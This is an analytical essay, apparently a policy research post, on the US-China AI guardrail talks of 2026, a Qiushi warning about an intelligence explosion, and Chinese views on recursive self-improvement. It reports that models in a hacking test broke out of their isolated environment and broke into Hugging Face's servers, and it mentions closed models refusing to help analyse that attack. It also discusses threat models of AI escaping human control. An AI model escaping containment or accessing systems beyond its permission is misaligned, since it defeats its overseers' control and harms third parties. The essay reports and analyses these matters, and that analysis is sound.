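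The remark wasn't purely a joke, though, because in October Trump followed "too super" by saying that this needs watching. He most likely added that to reassure the public, since it resembles his September promise to be careful and commits him to about as little. The approaching election may have been part of the reason, but it can't be all of it, because he was still making the remark a month after the vote.

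Xi is a less likely audience. RT's report came about three weeks after one summit and five weeks before the next, and the December remark came two weeks after the second summit. If Trump did say it in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the timing would fit Xi as the audience, but Trump would have been repeating a line he had already used for another purpose.

Trump's policy does not support reading "too super" as a call for a ceiling on AI capability. He has named no level, has promised no brakes, and settled for a voluntary accord with the companies that any limit would apply to. This reading could become plausible again if the guardrails turn out to restrict how capable AI systems may become.

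A fear of losing control is harder to rule out, because Trump may be more worried than he lets on. He found AI alarming in 2024 and has presumably heard much more about it since, some of it from the executives he hosted for lunch. But his public statements in September were dismissive, and the title of Thibodeau's post, a pun, is weak evidence that he fears superintelligence.

Even so, his tone has shifted a little. In mid-September he said the dangers "won't happen", but since October he has allowed, at least as a joke, that AI could be "too super". He hasn't said at what point it would become so.

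## What Trump and Xi agreed about AI guardrails

Whether Trump has accepted any limit on AI depends mostly on what he and Xi agreed at their meetings in September and November. In September, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a line for reporting AI incidents, and both published this in nearly the same words. The November results are much vaguer. Trump said that he and Xi would do joint guardrails, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but neither commitment appears in the Chinese government's account of the meeting.

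### The September agreement

The channel took about four months to arrange. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start a government dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, from CISS, a research center at Tsinghua University. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials would meet before Xi's visit, in the first such dialogue under the Trump administration. The two teams discussed AI during trade consultations just before the summit, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Berkowitz reports that Bessent focused on the incident channel at those meetings, which helps explain why a Treasury Secretary later described an agreement on military AI.

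For most of the summit, little seemed likely to come of this. On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis*, a blog post for the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, that the two presidents had ended the summit without a formal AI agreement. A few hours later, at 11:29 p.m. in Washington, the White House announced the dialogue and the channel in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). The blog post was still right in a narrow sense, because a fact sheet is one government's summary of results and nobody has to sign it.

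Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's three-sentence passage on AI. According to the passage, the two countries "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange due by November. They also "agreed to establish" a channel for SI incidents. The White House was therefore treating the talks as already under way and the channel as still planned.

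China's State Council published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, and they match almost word for word. The Chinese version has "AI" where the American one has "SI", and it promises the next exchange "in" November rather than "by" November. The texts are so similar that officials had almost certainly negotiated the wording. This agreement has the best evidence of any that Trump and Xi are said to have made about AI.

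An incident channel is useful when one government might mistake an accident for an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agent, trying to finish an ordinary task, breaks into a Chinese power company's network. Engineers in China see an intrusion from the United States. An American official could use the channel to explain what happened and pass on technical details that would help the engineers shut the agent out. Chinese officials might not believe the explanation, but they would have it before deciding how to respond.

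For the line to work, the governments have to agree in advance on who will answer at any hour, how much a caller must disclose, and which incidents warrant a call, since AI systems misbehave in small ways all the time. Berkowitz notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough, or what either side would have to tell the other. It's also unclear whether the line is operating yet.

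According to CBS News, the two governments agreed at the same summit to speed up work on military crisis communications. This could matter as much as the AI line, because the most dangerous AI incident would probably involve weapons, and military officers would need to talk to each other. Analysts in the CBS report saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

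### An hour in Shenzhen

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the November meeting lasted about an hour. By the Chinese account, Xi raised Taiwan, trade, drugs, illegal migration, telephone fraud and AI, and Trump also wanted to talk about farm exports and Iran. In an hour, the presidents could have approved a sentence on AI that their officials had prepared, or agreed in general terms that guardrails were a good idea, but they can't have negotiated the details themselves.

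Trump's description suggests that he and Xi agreed in general terms. BigGo Finance reports that he told NBC the same day, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition". These quotations were probably translated into another language and back, so "at least" and "minimum" may not be his exact words. BigGo Finance converts its dollar figures into yen, which suggests that the article was first written in Japanese. It also quotes Trump as describing "a relationship that was very unbalanced", where Ng quotes him as saying "very lopsided relationship".

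BigGo Finance writes in its summary that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it, which probably makes the conversation sound more dramatic than it was. In the interview, Trump said "We talked about SI", and under his own order SI means AI of every kind. According to the body of the report, the term they left undefined was "minimum". They presumably didn't define superintelligence either, but Trump's quoted remarks don't suggest that they discussed machines far beyond human ability.

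At the White House the next day, Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". RIA Novosti translated this as an agreement to *develop* guardrails together, and added an editors' note defining the word as safety rules for AI. In both versions, the two governments still had to produce the guardrails.

Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. He counted the agreement among the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report.

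### The two accounts side by side

The American account comes mostly from interviews and a press conference. China's comes from a formal readout, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), which the state news agency Xinhua published on the afternoon of the meeting. The readout gives Xi's remarks, Trump's remarks, and a short passage on what both sides agreed. AI comes up in both leaders' remarks but not in the passage on what they agreed.

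Xi mentioned AI last in his list of topics, saying that China and the United States should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. According to Xinhua, Trump wanted closer cooperation in "farm products, energy, super intelligence and other fields". Xinhua used the ordinary Chinese word for AI in Xi's sentence and the Chinese for "super intelligence" in Trump's.

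The only new agreement in the joint passage is to draw up an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", in the words of the official English version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The plan could cover AI, but the readout doesn't list its contents.

| Point | American statements | Chinese readout |
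|---|---|---|
| The leaders discussed AI | Yes | Yes |
| The countries should work together on it | Trump says both have a strong interest | Xi wants coordination on risks; Trump wants cooperation |
| Joint guardrails | Trump says they will do some | Absent |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent says they agreed on this | Absent |
| AI always under human control | Only for military decisions | Xi says both countries should ensure it |
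| An action plan for the whole relationship | Absent from the remarks on AI | Both sides agreed to draw one up |

Neither government has defined its main terms. Trump hasn't said what a guardrail is, Bessent hasn't said how involved a human must be, and Xi hasn't said what counts as control. The phrase "safety risks" in the readout is also ambiguous, because the Chinese word 安全 covers both safety and security. Xi could have meant AI that escapes its operators, hackers who use AI, or both.

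China's silence on the guardrails may not mean much. At the September summit, China confirmed the channel in a separate text two days after the presidents met. Xinhua published the November readout within hours, so a fuller list of results might have followed later. Trump was also speaking of guardrails in the future tense, and a government has little reason to record a plan to write rules.

There is also some reason to distrust the American account, because the White House earlier claimed that Xi had accepted the name "super intelligence", and China didn't confirm it. But Bessent's claim is more believable, because Xi said on the record that AI must always remain under human control, and that would include AI in the armed forces. Xi would have had no trouble agreeing to the military version if Trump had put it to him. I think some such exchange probably took place, but it is much less likely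 that China regards it as a commitment.

### What kind of guardrail

"Guardrails" could mean several quite different things. One is a communication channel, which obliges governments to tell each other about certain events. It doesn't make any AI system weaker or slower, and its main drawback is some embarrassment for a government that has to report its own accident.

Rules on use restrict what people do with AI without making the systems less capable. Examples include requiring an officer to approve each air strike and banning the use of AI to design biological weapons. Governments like such rules because they can apply them to soldiers or criminals without restricting the companies that build the models.

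A limit on development, such as a cap on training compute, restricts which systems anyone may build, or how quickly. Only this kind of limit could prevent superintelligence from being built, and it would cost the leading companies a great deal.

A verification duty lets each side check what the other is doing, for example by sending inspectors to a data center. It doesn't restrict AI by itself, but without it a country that keeps an agreement has to worry that its rival is secretly breaking it.

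The September dialogue and incident line are both about communication, and Bessent's military commitment is a rule about how AI is used. Neither government has announced a limit on development or an obligation to let the other verify anything. Trump's "joint guardrails" may simply be his name for the military commitment and the incident line together, or they may be something further that officials have yet to write. Reuters's account of what Bessent said mentions "other safeguards" alongside human involvement but gives no details.

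Xi's request for human control is the hardest to classify. Read loosely, it means that a person can always switch the system off or overrule it, a standard most current products would meet. A strict reading would commit both countries to stop development before a company builds a system that nobody can control, because no government could then keep that system under human control with rules about its use. Xi may have meant this, but he made the request in one sentence at the end of a list that also covered telephone fraud, and he didn't propose any means of enforcing it.

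### The military commitment and its predecessor

Bessent described the military commitment in two ways during the same interview. He said that humans should be involved in *any* military decision that AI makes, but also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a ship's air-defense system detected a missile and had a few seconds to fire, the broader version would require an officer to take part in the decision. The narrower version would let the system fire on its own, since intercepting one missile isn't a major operation.

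"Involved" is also a weak word, because it covers both a commander who spends a day studying a target before approving a strike and one who approves a hundred AI-selected targets in ten minutes without reading about any of them. If the rule permits the second kind of approval, it would prevent a war that no human started but do little to prevent mistakes during a war.

Xi had already made a narrower promise with Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden. In Lima in November 2024, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded this in their own readouts, so the evidence for it doesn't rest on one American official's recollection. The promise also covered a single, rare decision, and the launch of a nuclear weapon is easier to define than a "major military operation."

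The 2026 version, if Xi did agree to it, would go further than the 2024 one by covering conventional war. Keeping it would also require both countries to give up more. In 2024 they gave up very little, because neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. Leaving conventional operations to AI could bring a real advantage in speed, and each military will suspect that the other is tempted to do it. An outside observer would have trouble telling who had kept the promise, because a missile launched by software alone looks just like one that an officer approved. The Lima statement was also hard to verify, but that mattered less because neither side had much reason to cheat.

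Trump and Xi passed up an obvious chance to repeat the Lima promise. On the day they met, they issued a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin. Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) shows that the three leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration contains nothing about AI, though a clause on human control would have brought Russia into the commitment too. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) calls the declaration symbolic and reports that it sets no timetable for the nuclear dialogue. Putin said it had no ambitious goals and wouldn't force any country to comply.

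### Rejecting global rules while accepting guardrails with China

The same day he told NBC about minimum guardrails, Trump said he opposed "strong regulations that seek to control and suppress SI" and wouldn't allow them, according to BigGo Finance. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) presents the two leaders as opposites, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi calling for human control.

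Trump's positions may be consistent if they depend on who would write the rules. At the UN in September, he had rejected a global scheme to control AI. In a worldwide negotiation, countries with no leading AI companies could press for rules that fall mainly on American ones, and an international body might later add more. In a deal with Xi, Trump can refuse any sentence he dislikes, and the one country he regards as a serious rival would accept the same restriction. Someone who thinks that whoever wins in AI wins overall could consistently reject a global scheme and accept a deal with Xi.

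But this can't be the whole explanation, because his objection to strong regulation applies to domestic rules too. The content of the guardrails probably matters more. A hotline and a rule for generals don't slow down any American company. Bessent made nearly this point on CNBC when he said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. On this view, Trump accepted the guardrails because they were minimal, and would resist any that limited development.

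A less charitable explanation is that Trump told each audience what it wanted to hear, and that the guardrails will never lead to anything concrete. The missing definition fits this explanation well, but it is less convincing because his officials were already working on the incident line while he was publicly playing down guardrails.

Xi's request in Shenzhen was also more modest than the contrast in the headlines suggests. According to the readout, he asked Trump for coordination between their two countries and did not mention a global regulator. He had made much the same appeal in Washington in September, when he said that AI must develop under human control, as *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports. Xi has been more consistent than Trump but also vaguer, since Bessent's rule at least requires a person to take part before a major military operation begins.

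The two men's positions therefore differ mostly in breadth. Xi stated a principle that would cover every AI system, civilian or military, but attached no rule to it. Trump's side described only one rule for one area. Officials could fit that rule under Xi's principle fairly easily, and this would be the natural place to start if they want a joint text quickly. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group who was in Shenzhen that week, told Ng that the two sides might start with something relatively easy to build trust. He was talking about farm trade, which he contrasted with contentious subjects such as AI, but the same reasoning applies within AI, where human involvement in military decisions is one of the easier promises to make.

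### After Shenzhen

In the September texts, the two governments promised another exchange on AI by or in November. Yonhap took this to mean the Shenzhen summit. If so, the presidents' few minutes of conversation there met the deadline. It's unclear whether officials also held a separate round of talks, which could easily have gone unreported.

No text of the joint guardrails had become public by early December. Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year in the middle of the month, at the G20 summit in Miami. They already have to settle tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce that runs out on 10 January, so they will again have to fit AI in among other business. Bessent said he was approaching that summit with "a very realistic point of view". A modest but useful result would be for China to publish the military commitment in its own words, as it did with the incident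 channel within a day of the American announcement.

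## The Chinese Communist Party journal's warning of an intelligence explosion

Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that AI could threaten human survival. According to Thibodeau's summary, the article warns that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion". It does not call for slowing AI development. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

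The summary at the top of Thibodeau's post omits the article's title, author and recommendations. The author matters most, because a *Qiushi* article can carry the authority of the Party leadership or only that of a professor. *Qiushi* comes out twice a month and its mid-July issue was number 14, so the mid-November issue would be number 22. But the journal's website also publishes its own commentaries, which carry less weight, and people easily cite both kinds of article as "Qiushi".

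### The idea since 1965

The British mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in a 1965 paper. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and so on. Good wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. The *Qiushi* warning is about what happens if the machine doesn't meet that condition.

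*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) splits Good's idea into parts, discussing a "technology explosion" and an "industrial explosion" as well as an intelligence explosion. AI takeover is only one of the ten challenges it lists, along with highly destructive technologies and the concentration of power. Someone could therefore expect an intelligence explosion and worry mainly about which people would control it.

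The idea isn't new in China either. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes a Chinese scientist's argument, from about 2015, that machines could surpass humans partly because they could recursively improve themselves. He thought we would know by 2025 whether this was possible. He was hopeful about the result because he expected a "super brain" to be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than humanity.

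The easy discoveries come first, so better designers might not keep finding improvements quickly, as Good assumed they would. In a simple model of this, AI does all the research on a fixed supply of chips, and an AI with twice the ability counts as putting in twice the research effort per day. The outcome depends on *r*, the number of times AI's research ability doubles whenever the total effort so far doubles.

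If *r* is 0.5, total effort has to quadruple for ability to double, so each doubling of ability takes four times as much new effort as the one before. The AI doing the work is twice as able by then, so the doubling takes only twice as long. In general, each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the previous one, and the AI is twice as able, so it takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long. When *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before.

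If the first doubling takes a year, the results are as follows.

| *r* | First four doublings | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months | About 3.3 years |
| 1 | 12 months each | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 1, 2, 4 and 8 years | 1,023 years |

When *r* is 2, the model fits infinitely many doublings into less than three and a half years. Physical limits would stop the process before then. The model also treats *r* as constant, though it could easily fall as the remaining problems get harder, and then an explosion would start and fizzle out. (In the growth equation given earlier for ability *A*, the power is 2 − 1/*r* in these terms, and it passes 1 exactly when *r* does.)

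A government would find it harder to see an explosion coming if *r* were close to 1. Ten doublings take about six years if *r* is 1.2 and about 25 years if it is 0.8. But the second doubling takes nearly 11 months at 1.2 and just over 14 months at 0.8, and nobody measures research ability well enough to be confident about a difference that small. By the time the trend was obvious, AI would already be several times better at research.

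### "Explosion" or "burst"

The article's term is 智能爆发 (*zhìnéng bàofā*). Thibodeau reports that some Chinese readers take it in the looser sense of an "intelligence burst". The closer match for Good's phrase is 智能爆炸 (*zhìnéng bàozhà*), which uses the word for a bomb exploding. 爆发 is the usual verb for a volcano erupting or a war breaking out, and business reporters also use it for a sudden boom in demand.

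An explosion in Good's sense needs a feedback loop with *r* above 1, but a burst of intelligence can happen without any loop. If companies bought ten times as many chips in a year, their models might improve very quickly and then go back to improving at the old pace. Most people would call that a burst, and it could happen with *r* well below 1.

The two readings lead to different policies. A government that expects a burst can watch for trouble, write rules as it learns, and rely on emergency services when something goes wrong, because the pace will probably slow. In an explosion, those measures may come too late, because the most dangerous systems would arrive when officials had the least time to react. A government that took the technical reading seriously would want to decide beforehand how much research to hand over to AI and who could halt it.

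The choice of word doesn't settle which reading is right, because Chinese writers have also used 爆发 for Good's idea, and 爆炸 is also used loosely, as in the Chinese phrase for "information explosion". The context is better evidence. A boom in chatbots and factory robots wouldn't by itself give AI its own goals, so a writer who goes on to discuss AI goals and human survival probably means the technical idea. A passage on AI designing its own successors would make this nearly certain. Even on the looser reading, the text would still include a warning about human survival.

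A similar dispute over 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for AGI, shows that the meaning of an official phrase can also change. According to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, readers could reasonably take the term to mean "general-purpose AI" when Beijing used it in 2017. That reading no longer works in 2026, because the new Five-Year Plan treats 通用人工智能 as a separate track from general-purpose large models. Many Americans found the older reading comforting because it suggested they had more time. An American who wants to believe that Beijing is worried about superintelligence has a similar motive to translate 爆发 as "explosion".

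### The argument and the objections to it

The warning depends on four claims: AI becomes able to improve itself, the improvement speeds up, the resulting system has goals people didn't intend, and people can't stop it from acting on them. Chinese writers, some of them in Party publications, had disputed all four in the months before the article came out.

In June, Yang Jianlei challenged the idea of AI as an independent force in an essay for *Red Flag Manuscripts*, a sister journal of *Qiushi*. The essay was part of *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), or "The stronger AI gets, the more we need what?" He describes large models as statistical systems and calls AI a new "tool of production", with no consciousness or moral responsibility. He thinks the panic about machines replacing humans comes from ignorance of the technology and could lead to strategic mistakes. But AI doesn't need consciousness to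 improve itself, for example by finding a cheaper way to train its successor. Yang himself writes that machines are turning from passive tools into "active collaborating agents" that can perceive and decide.

A more practical objection is that AI still needs people. Fang Shimin (2026), a science writer known for exposing academic fraud, notes in *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？* ("How big is the danger of AI, really?") that AI can already write its own code but still relies on human judgment. He doesn't find this very reassuring. He says the big companies want to remove humans from the process, and that AI that evolved without them could get out of control, much as living things evolve without anyone's direction.

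The claim that improvement speeds up is probably the weakest of the four, because nobody knows *r*. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese scientists increasingly see self-improvement as a route to AGI but don't generally picture a rapid explosion driven by software alone. If they are right that AI needs more than software to improve, progress would be limited by how fast people can supply the rest.

Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University, challenges the idea that AI progresses smoothly from narrow AI through general AI to superintelligence. In *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* (2025), a paper in a leading Chinese social science journal, he compares AI's development to a rock that has cracked but not quite split. One crack separates tools from agents, and another opens when a superintelligent agent becomes a knower in its own right. If he is right, a thousandfold gain in research ability might still not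 carry AI across a crack. This offers little reassurance, because a sudden crossing would give people less warning than smooth progress would.

The best defence of what the *Qiushi* warning says about goals is a commentary published on the journal's website on 24 July. Zhong Yan (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), explains how an AI system can do harm without malice. A break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, prompted the commentary. OpenAI had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model could exploit security flaws. It had relaxed their safety restrictions for the test, but still barred them from direct access to the internet. The models broke out of their isolated environment, worked out that Hugging Face might have material about the test, and got into its servers. Zhong compares them to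 an exam candidate who climbs out of the hall to search the teacher's drawers for the answers.

Zhong attributes the models' behavior to a goal that was too narrow. He cites Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and uses up the whole Earth to do it. He adds that even if each thing people say to an AI is safe, the outcome may not be, because the AI can combine hundreds or thousands of small steps into a route its designers never imagined.

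These models didn't develop a new goal. They pursued the one they had, in a test meant to bring out hacking, which is a fair reason not to treat the incident as the start of a robot rebellion. But the *Qiushi* warning requires only that an AI's goals conflict with human expectations, and OpenAI presumably didn't expect the models to break into another company. Yann LeCun, whom Zhong also quotes, argues that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. That is a good objection to the idea that AI will want power for its own sake, but not to the paperclip example, which involves no human motives.

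The last claim is that people couldn't stop such a system. In September, Yu Yongjie's commentary in Beijing Youth Daily, *最该被恐惧的，是手握“致命武器”的人* (2026) ("What we should fear most is the people holding the 'deadly weapon'"), argued that the real danger is the people who hold the technology. Yu notes that no technology has yet ended the world, and that people set on attacking each other can kill with a tree branch. When AI models break out in experiments, he says, people still decide what to develop and whether to release it.

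Yu is right that companies decide what to build, which is a reason to regulate them. But nobody at OpenAI decided to break into Hugging Face. We can also learn little from the record of past technologies, since none of them could plan, and if one had wiped out humanity, we wouldn't be here to observe it. Fang is more careful. He dismisses extinction by superintelligence as too much science fiction, but thinks a major disaster from AI that escapes control is increasingly likely.

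The *Qiushi* warning is also much weaker than its best-known Western counterparts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that has worked on the problem for over two decades. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) says that if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, the result will be an unprecedented catastrophe. The *Qiushi* warning, as Thibodeau summarizes it, is that AI could threaten survival in an intelligence explosion. A reader who puts the chance of an explosion at one in fifty, and the chance that it would go badly at one in ten, can accept that claim and see no reason to change any policy.

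### Who signs a Qiushi article

*Qiushi* belongs to the Party's Central Committee, so its editors don't print anything they expect the leadership to object to, but not every article is a statement of policy. The byline is usually the best guide to an article's authority.

The most authoritative articles are by Xi himself. Each issue normally opens with one, often the text of a speech, and Party members around the country study it. Articles by the journal's editorial department rank next and often explain what Xi meant, followed by pieces by an unnamed "commentator", which give the approved interpretation of a policy and rarely contain anything new. The journal's website published one such piece, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), two days after Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in July.

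A minister's signed article carries the authority of the ministry, but the authority of an article published under a pen name is harder to judge. The July issue of the print journal carried an article on AI, *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always remain a human tool") (Wen Ping, 2026), under what the translators identify as a commentary pen name. Zhong Yan is probably a pen name too. Such names usually stand for a group of writers or an office, which gives a piece some institutional backing while leaving the leadership free to ignore it.

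Scholars have the least authority. *Red Flag Manuscripts* introduced Yang Jianlei and two other experts with a note that it had invited them to discuss AI from different angles, "for readers' reference". Editors who print such an essay are telling readers its view is respectable, but they may print the opposite view a month later.

If the November article came from the editorial department, it would be good evidence that senior Party officials regard AI as a possible threat to human survival. If a computer scientist signed it, it would mainly show that Party editors now let scientists say so in the journal. Until someone identifies the byline, it is safer to assume that a scientist wrote it. The article would still be newsworthy, because many cadres read *Qiushi* to find out what they can safely say.

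### Earlier warnings about losing control

Chinese official writers had been discussing the risk of losing control of AI for some time. In September 2024, a national standards committee published an AI safety framework that listed the risk of AI trying to seize control from humans. But it was a technical document that few Party officials outside the field would have read.

The main Party line of 2026 comes from Xi's speech on 17 July. He said that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, and compared it to a *qianlima*, a legendary horse that can run a thousand *li* in a day. This horse, he said, should run both fast and steadily. Two days later, the website's commentator expanded on this, writing that stability without speed is stagnation and speed without stability is recklessness. He listed three quite ordinary dangers: biased algorithms, filter bubbles and the abuse of data.

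Zhong's commentary came out on the same website only five days later and describes much bigger dangers. He cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI gets completely out of control, and Elon Musk's warning that it could threaten human survival. He concludes that more and more people consider loss of control a "real" risk. The most likely reason for the change is the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had just disclosed. The break-in also gave Chinese writers a convenient example, because an American company was to blame. Zhong says American policy pays too little attention to safety and could let AI run "off the rails".

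People's Daily, the Central Committee's newspaper, discussed the incident on 6 August in *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* ("Riding the AI *qianlima* well"). Meng Fanzhe (2026) concluded that governance had fallen behind the technology and that countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Several closed models had refused to help analyse the attack because of their safety guardrails, so the victims used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, on their own machines. Meng drew the lesson that openness makes AI safer.

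Twelve days later the newspaper published *让人工智能这匹千里马跑得又快又稳* (Chen Bailiang and Li Minrong, 2026), a theory article by two researchers at a provincial institute for the study of Xi's thought. It says that risks including loss of control could "ultimately rebound on human welfare" and cancel the gains from speed. It also describes AI as a winner-takes-all contest in which a country that is one step slow may lose the initiative. Both points follow from Xi's metaphor, but the article does not explain how to choose between them when they conflict.

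*PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) summarises the Ministry of State Security's warnings about a different danger, AI that produces persuasive, human-sounding text on an industrial scale. The ministry fears that this could threaten the Party's leadership and the socialist system. It also warns of AI-made weapons and of spying. Chinese officials often mean these dangers when they speak of AI "safety", and a treaty on superintelligence would not address them.

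Some Party publications had come closer to the November warning. In August, *Qunzhong*, the journal of the Jiangsu provincial Party committee, published *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* (2026) ("Answering the questions of the times on AI development"), which includes an essay by Tang Shiqi, dean of international studies at Peking University. Tang asks whether people can avoid giving up their place as masters of the world to something cleverer. He worries that AI learns from people who still cheat, plunder and make war, and he expects relations between people and AI to be "complex and dangerous" until people treat each other better.

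### Is it the strongest warning so far?

Sheehan's claim is hardest to reconcile with *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026) ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"), a dialogue published in People's Daily (人民日报) on 9 January. Peng Fei, a commentator for the newspaper, talked to Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also runs a safety institute in Beijing. Zeng said it would be better to slow down a little and lay solid foundations for safety than to rush and lead human society into a danger from which it could never recover.

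Zeng's warning in People's Daily is at least as strong as the one in *Qiushi*, and the newspaper is at least as authoritative as the journal. Zeng was also more specific about the problem. He said current training, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns their preferences, probably won't work on a superintelligence. He would rather it develop its own moral intuition and empathy than have people give it rules, and he wants an international body with real power to coordinate safety.

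But Zeng was speaking for himself. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an English version of the interview with "Better slow than sorry" in its headline, carries a note that the views aren't necessarily the newspaper's. He often says such things, and at a forum in Beijing in July he said that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction "has always existed", according to *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), a report on the nationalist-leaning news site 观察者网. Zhong likewise presented the threat to survival as Musk's view and balanced it with LeCun's doubts.

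Sheehan's claim is plausible if the *Qiushi* article presents the danger as the journal's own view, or at least as an official writer's. If it is another scientist's essay, the January dialogue is arguably stronger. Either way, the step up from July is smaller than it looks to someone who has only read about the November article, because most of the argument, including the paperclip example, was already on *Qiushi*'s website.

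Thibodeau notes that some may read the article as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy. Xi's remarks in Shenzhen three days later fit that reading, because he asked for human control of AI in much the same words as before and said nothing in public about human survival. But the Party sometimes uses its journals to test an idea before leaders adopt it. A Chinese leader who wanted to prepare officials for an agreement on superintelligence would have good reason to start with an article like this.

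The Chinese public may be less receptive. Yu claims that Chinese society is far more optimistic about AI than the West, and he credits the political system. He says Americans expect rich companies to buy the government and do as they please, while Chinese people trust the state to correct any force that harms the public. He offers no survey, and a Party-run newspaper has an interest in promoting this explanation. The explanation also fits poorly with the *Qiushi* article, because if AI's own goals are the danger, a state that controls companies has solved only part of the problem.

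### Why there is no call to slow down

The journal's warning about human survival doesn't include a call to slow down. That fits the Party line well, though it may seem odd to a Western reader. Since July, official writers have had to praise both speed and steadiness, so asking for less speed would contradict half of Xi's sentence. Zeng spoke of slowing down six months before Xi's speech, and even then much of his advice was for other countries. Peng had just complained that some developed countries were developing superintelligence with the accelerator "pressed to the floor", and Zeng answered that states with advanced technology had a greater duty to prevent blind development.

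In his July commentary, Zhong says the answer to the danger is "certainly not" to refuse to develop or use AI. He instead recommends the usual laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans, along with clear limits on what AI agents may decide. He also asks the world's leading AI companies to be prudent and add the necessary guardrails to their models. The November recommendations were probably similar, since the same Party line applied.

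These measures make sense for accidents like the Hugging Face one, where engineers noticed the intruder and could investigate afterwards. They are much less suited to an intelligence explosion. In the model with *r* at 2, an emergency team that needed six months to understand each new system would keep up at first, but by the fourth doubling the system would be replaced before the team finished.

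## How Chinese companies and scholars talk about self-improving AI and superintelligence

Some Chinese companies openly say they are trying to build AI that can improve itself, which is how an intelligence explosion would start. In September, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), the Beijing company that makes the GLM models, told investors that its next model would be "fully self-training". Thibodeau reports that Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

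The systems they have built are more modest. Zhipu has an AI agent that helps engineers speed up the software that runs one of its models, and Yao's remark includes no claim to have built a system. Zhipu also describes self-improvement as a way to reach AGI and says little about what might come afterwards. Alibaba is the big exception, because in 2025 its chief executive named superintelligence as the goal.

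### Four stages of self-improvement

"Self-improving" can describe anything from a coding assistant to an AI that designs its own successor, so it helps to separate four stages. In the first, *writing code*, a person decides what program the laboratory needs and the AI writes it. In the second, *running experiments*, the AI also launches the test, reads the results and fixes whatever broke. In the third, *choosing experiments*, the AI decides which questions are worth the computing time. In the fourth, *training a successor unaided*, the AI does all of this for a complete new model, including judging whether the new model is better than the old one.

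The later stages are harder mostly because mistakes take longer to show up. A bad line of code often fails within seconds, but a badly chosen experiment can use up a month of computing before anyone realises it addressed the wrong question. So I expect AI to get through the first two stages much faster than the third.

Chinese writers have made similar scales. *号称人类造的最后一个AI 要来了，刷屏全网的RSI 是什么* (2026), an explainer on the business news site 虎嗅, uses five levels. It puts most current work at the second or third, where AI looks for ways to improve and decides what experience to learn from. At the fifth, AI can change the method of improvement itself. Two obstacles to reaching that level are that models tend to forget old skills when they learn new ones, and that research judgment is hard to automate.

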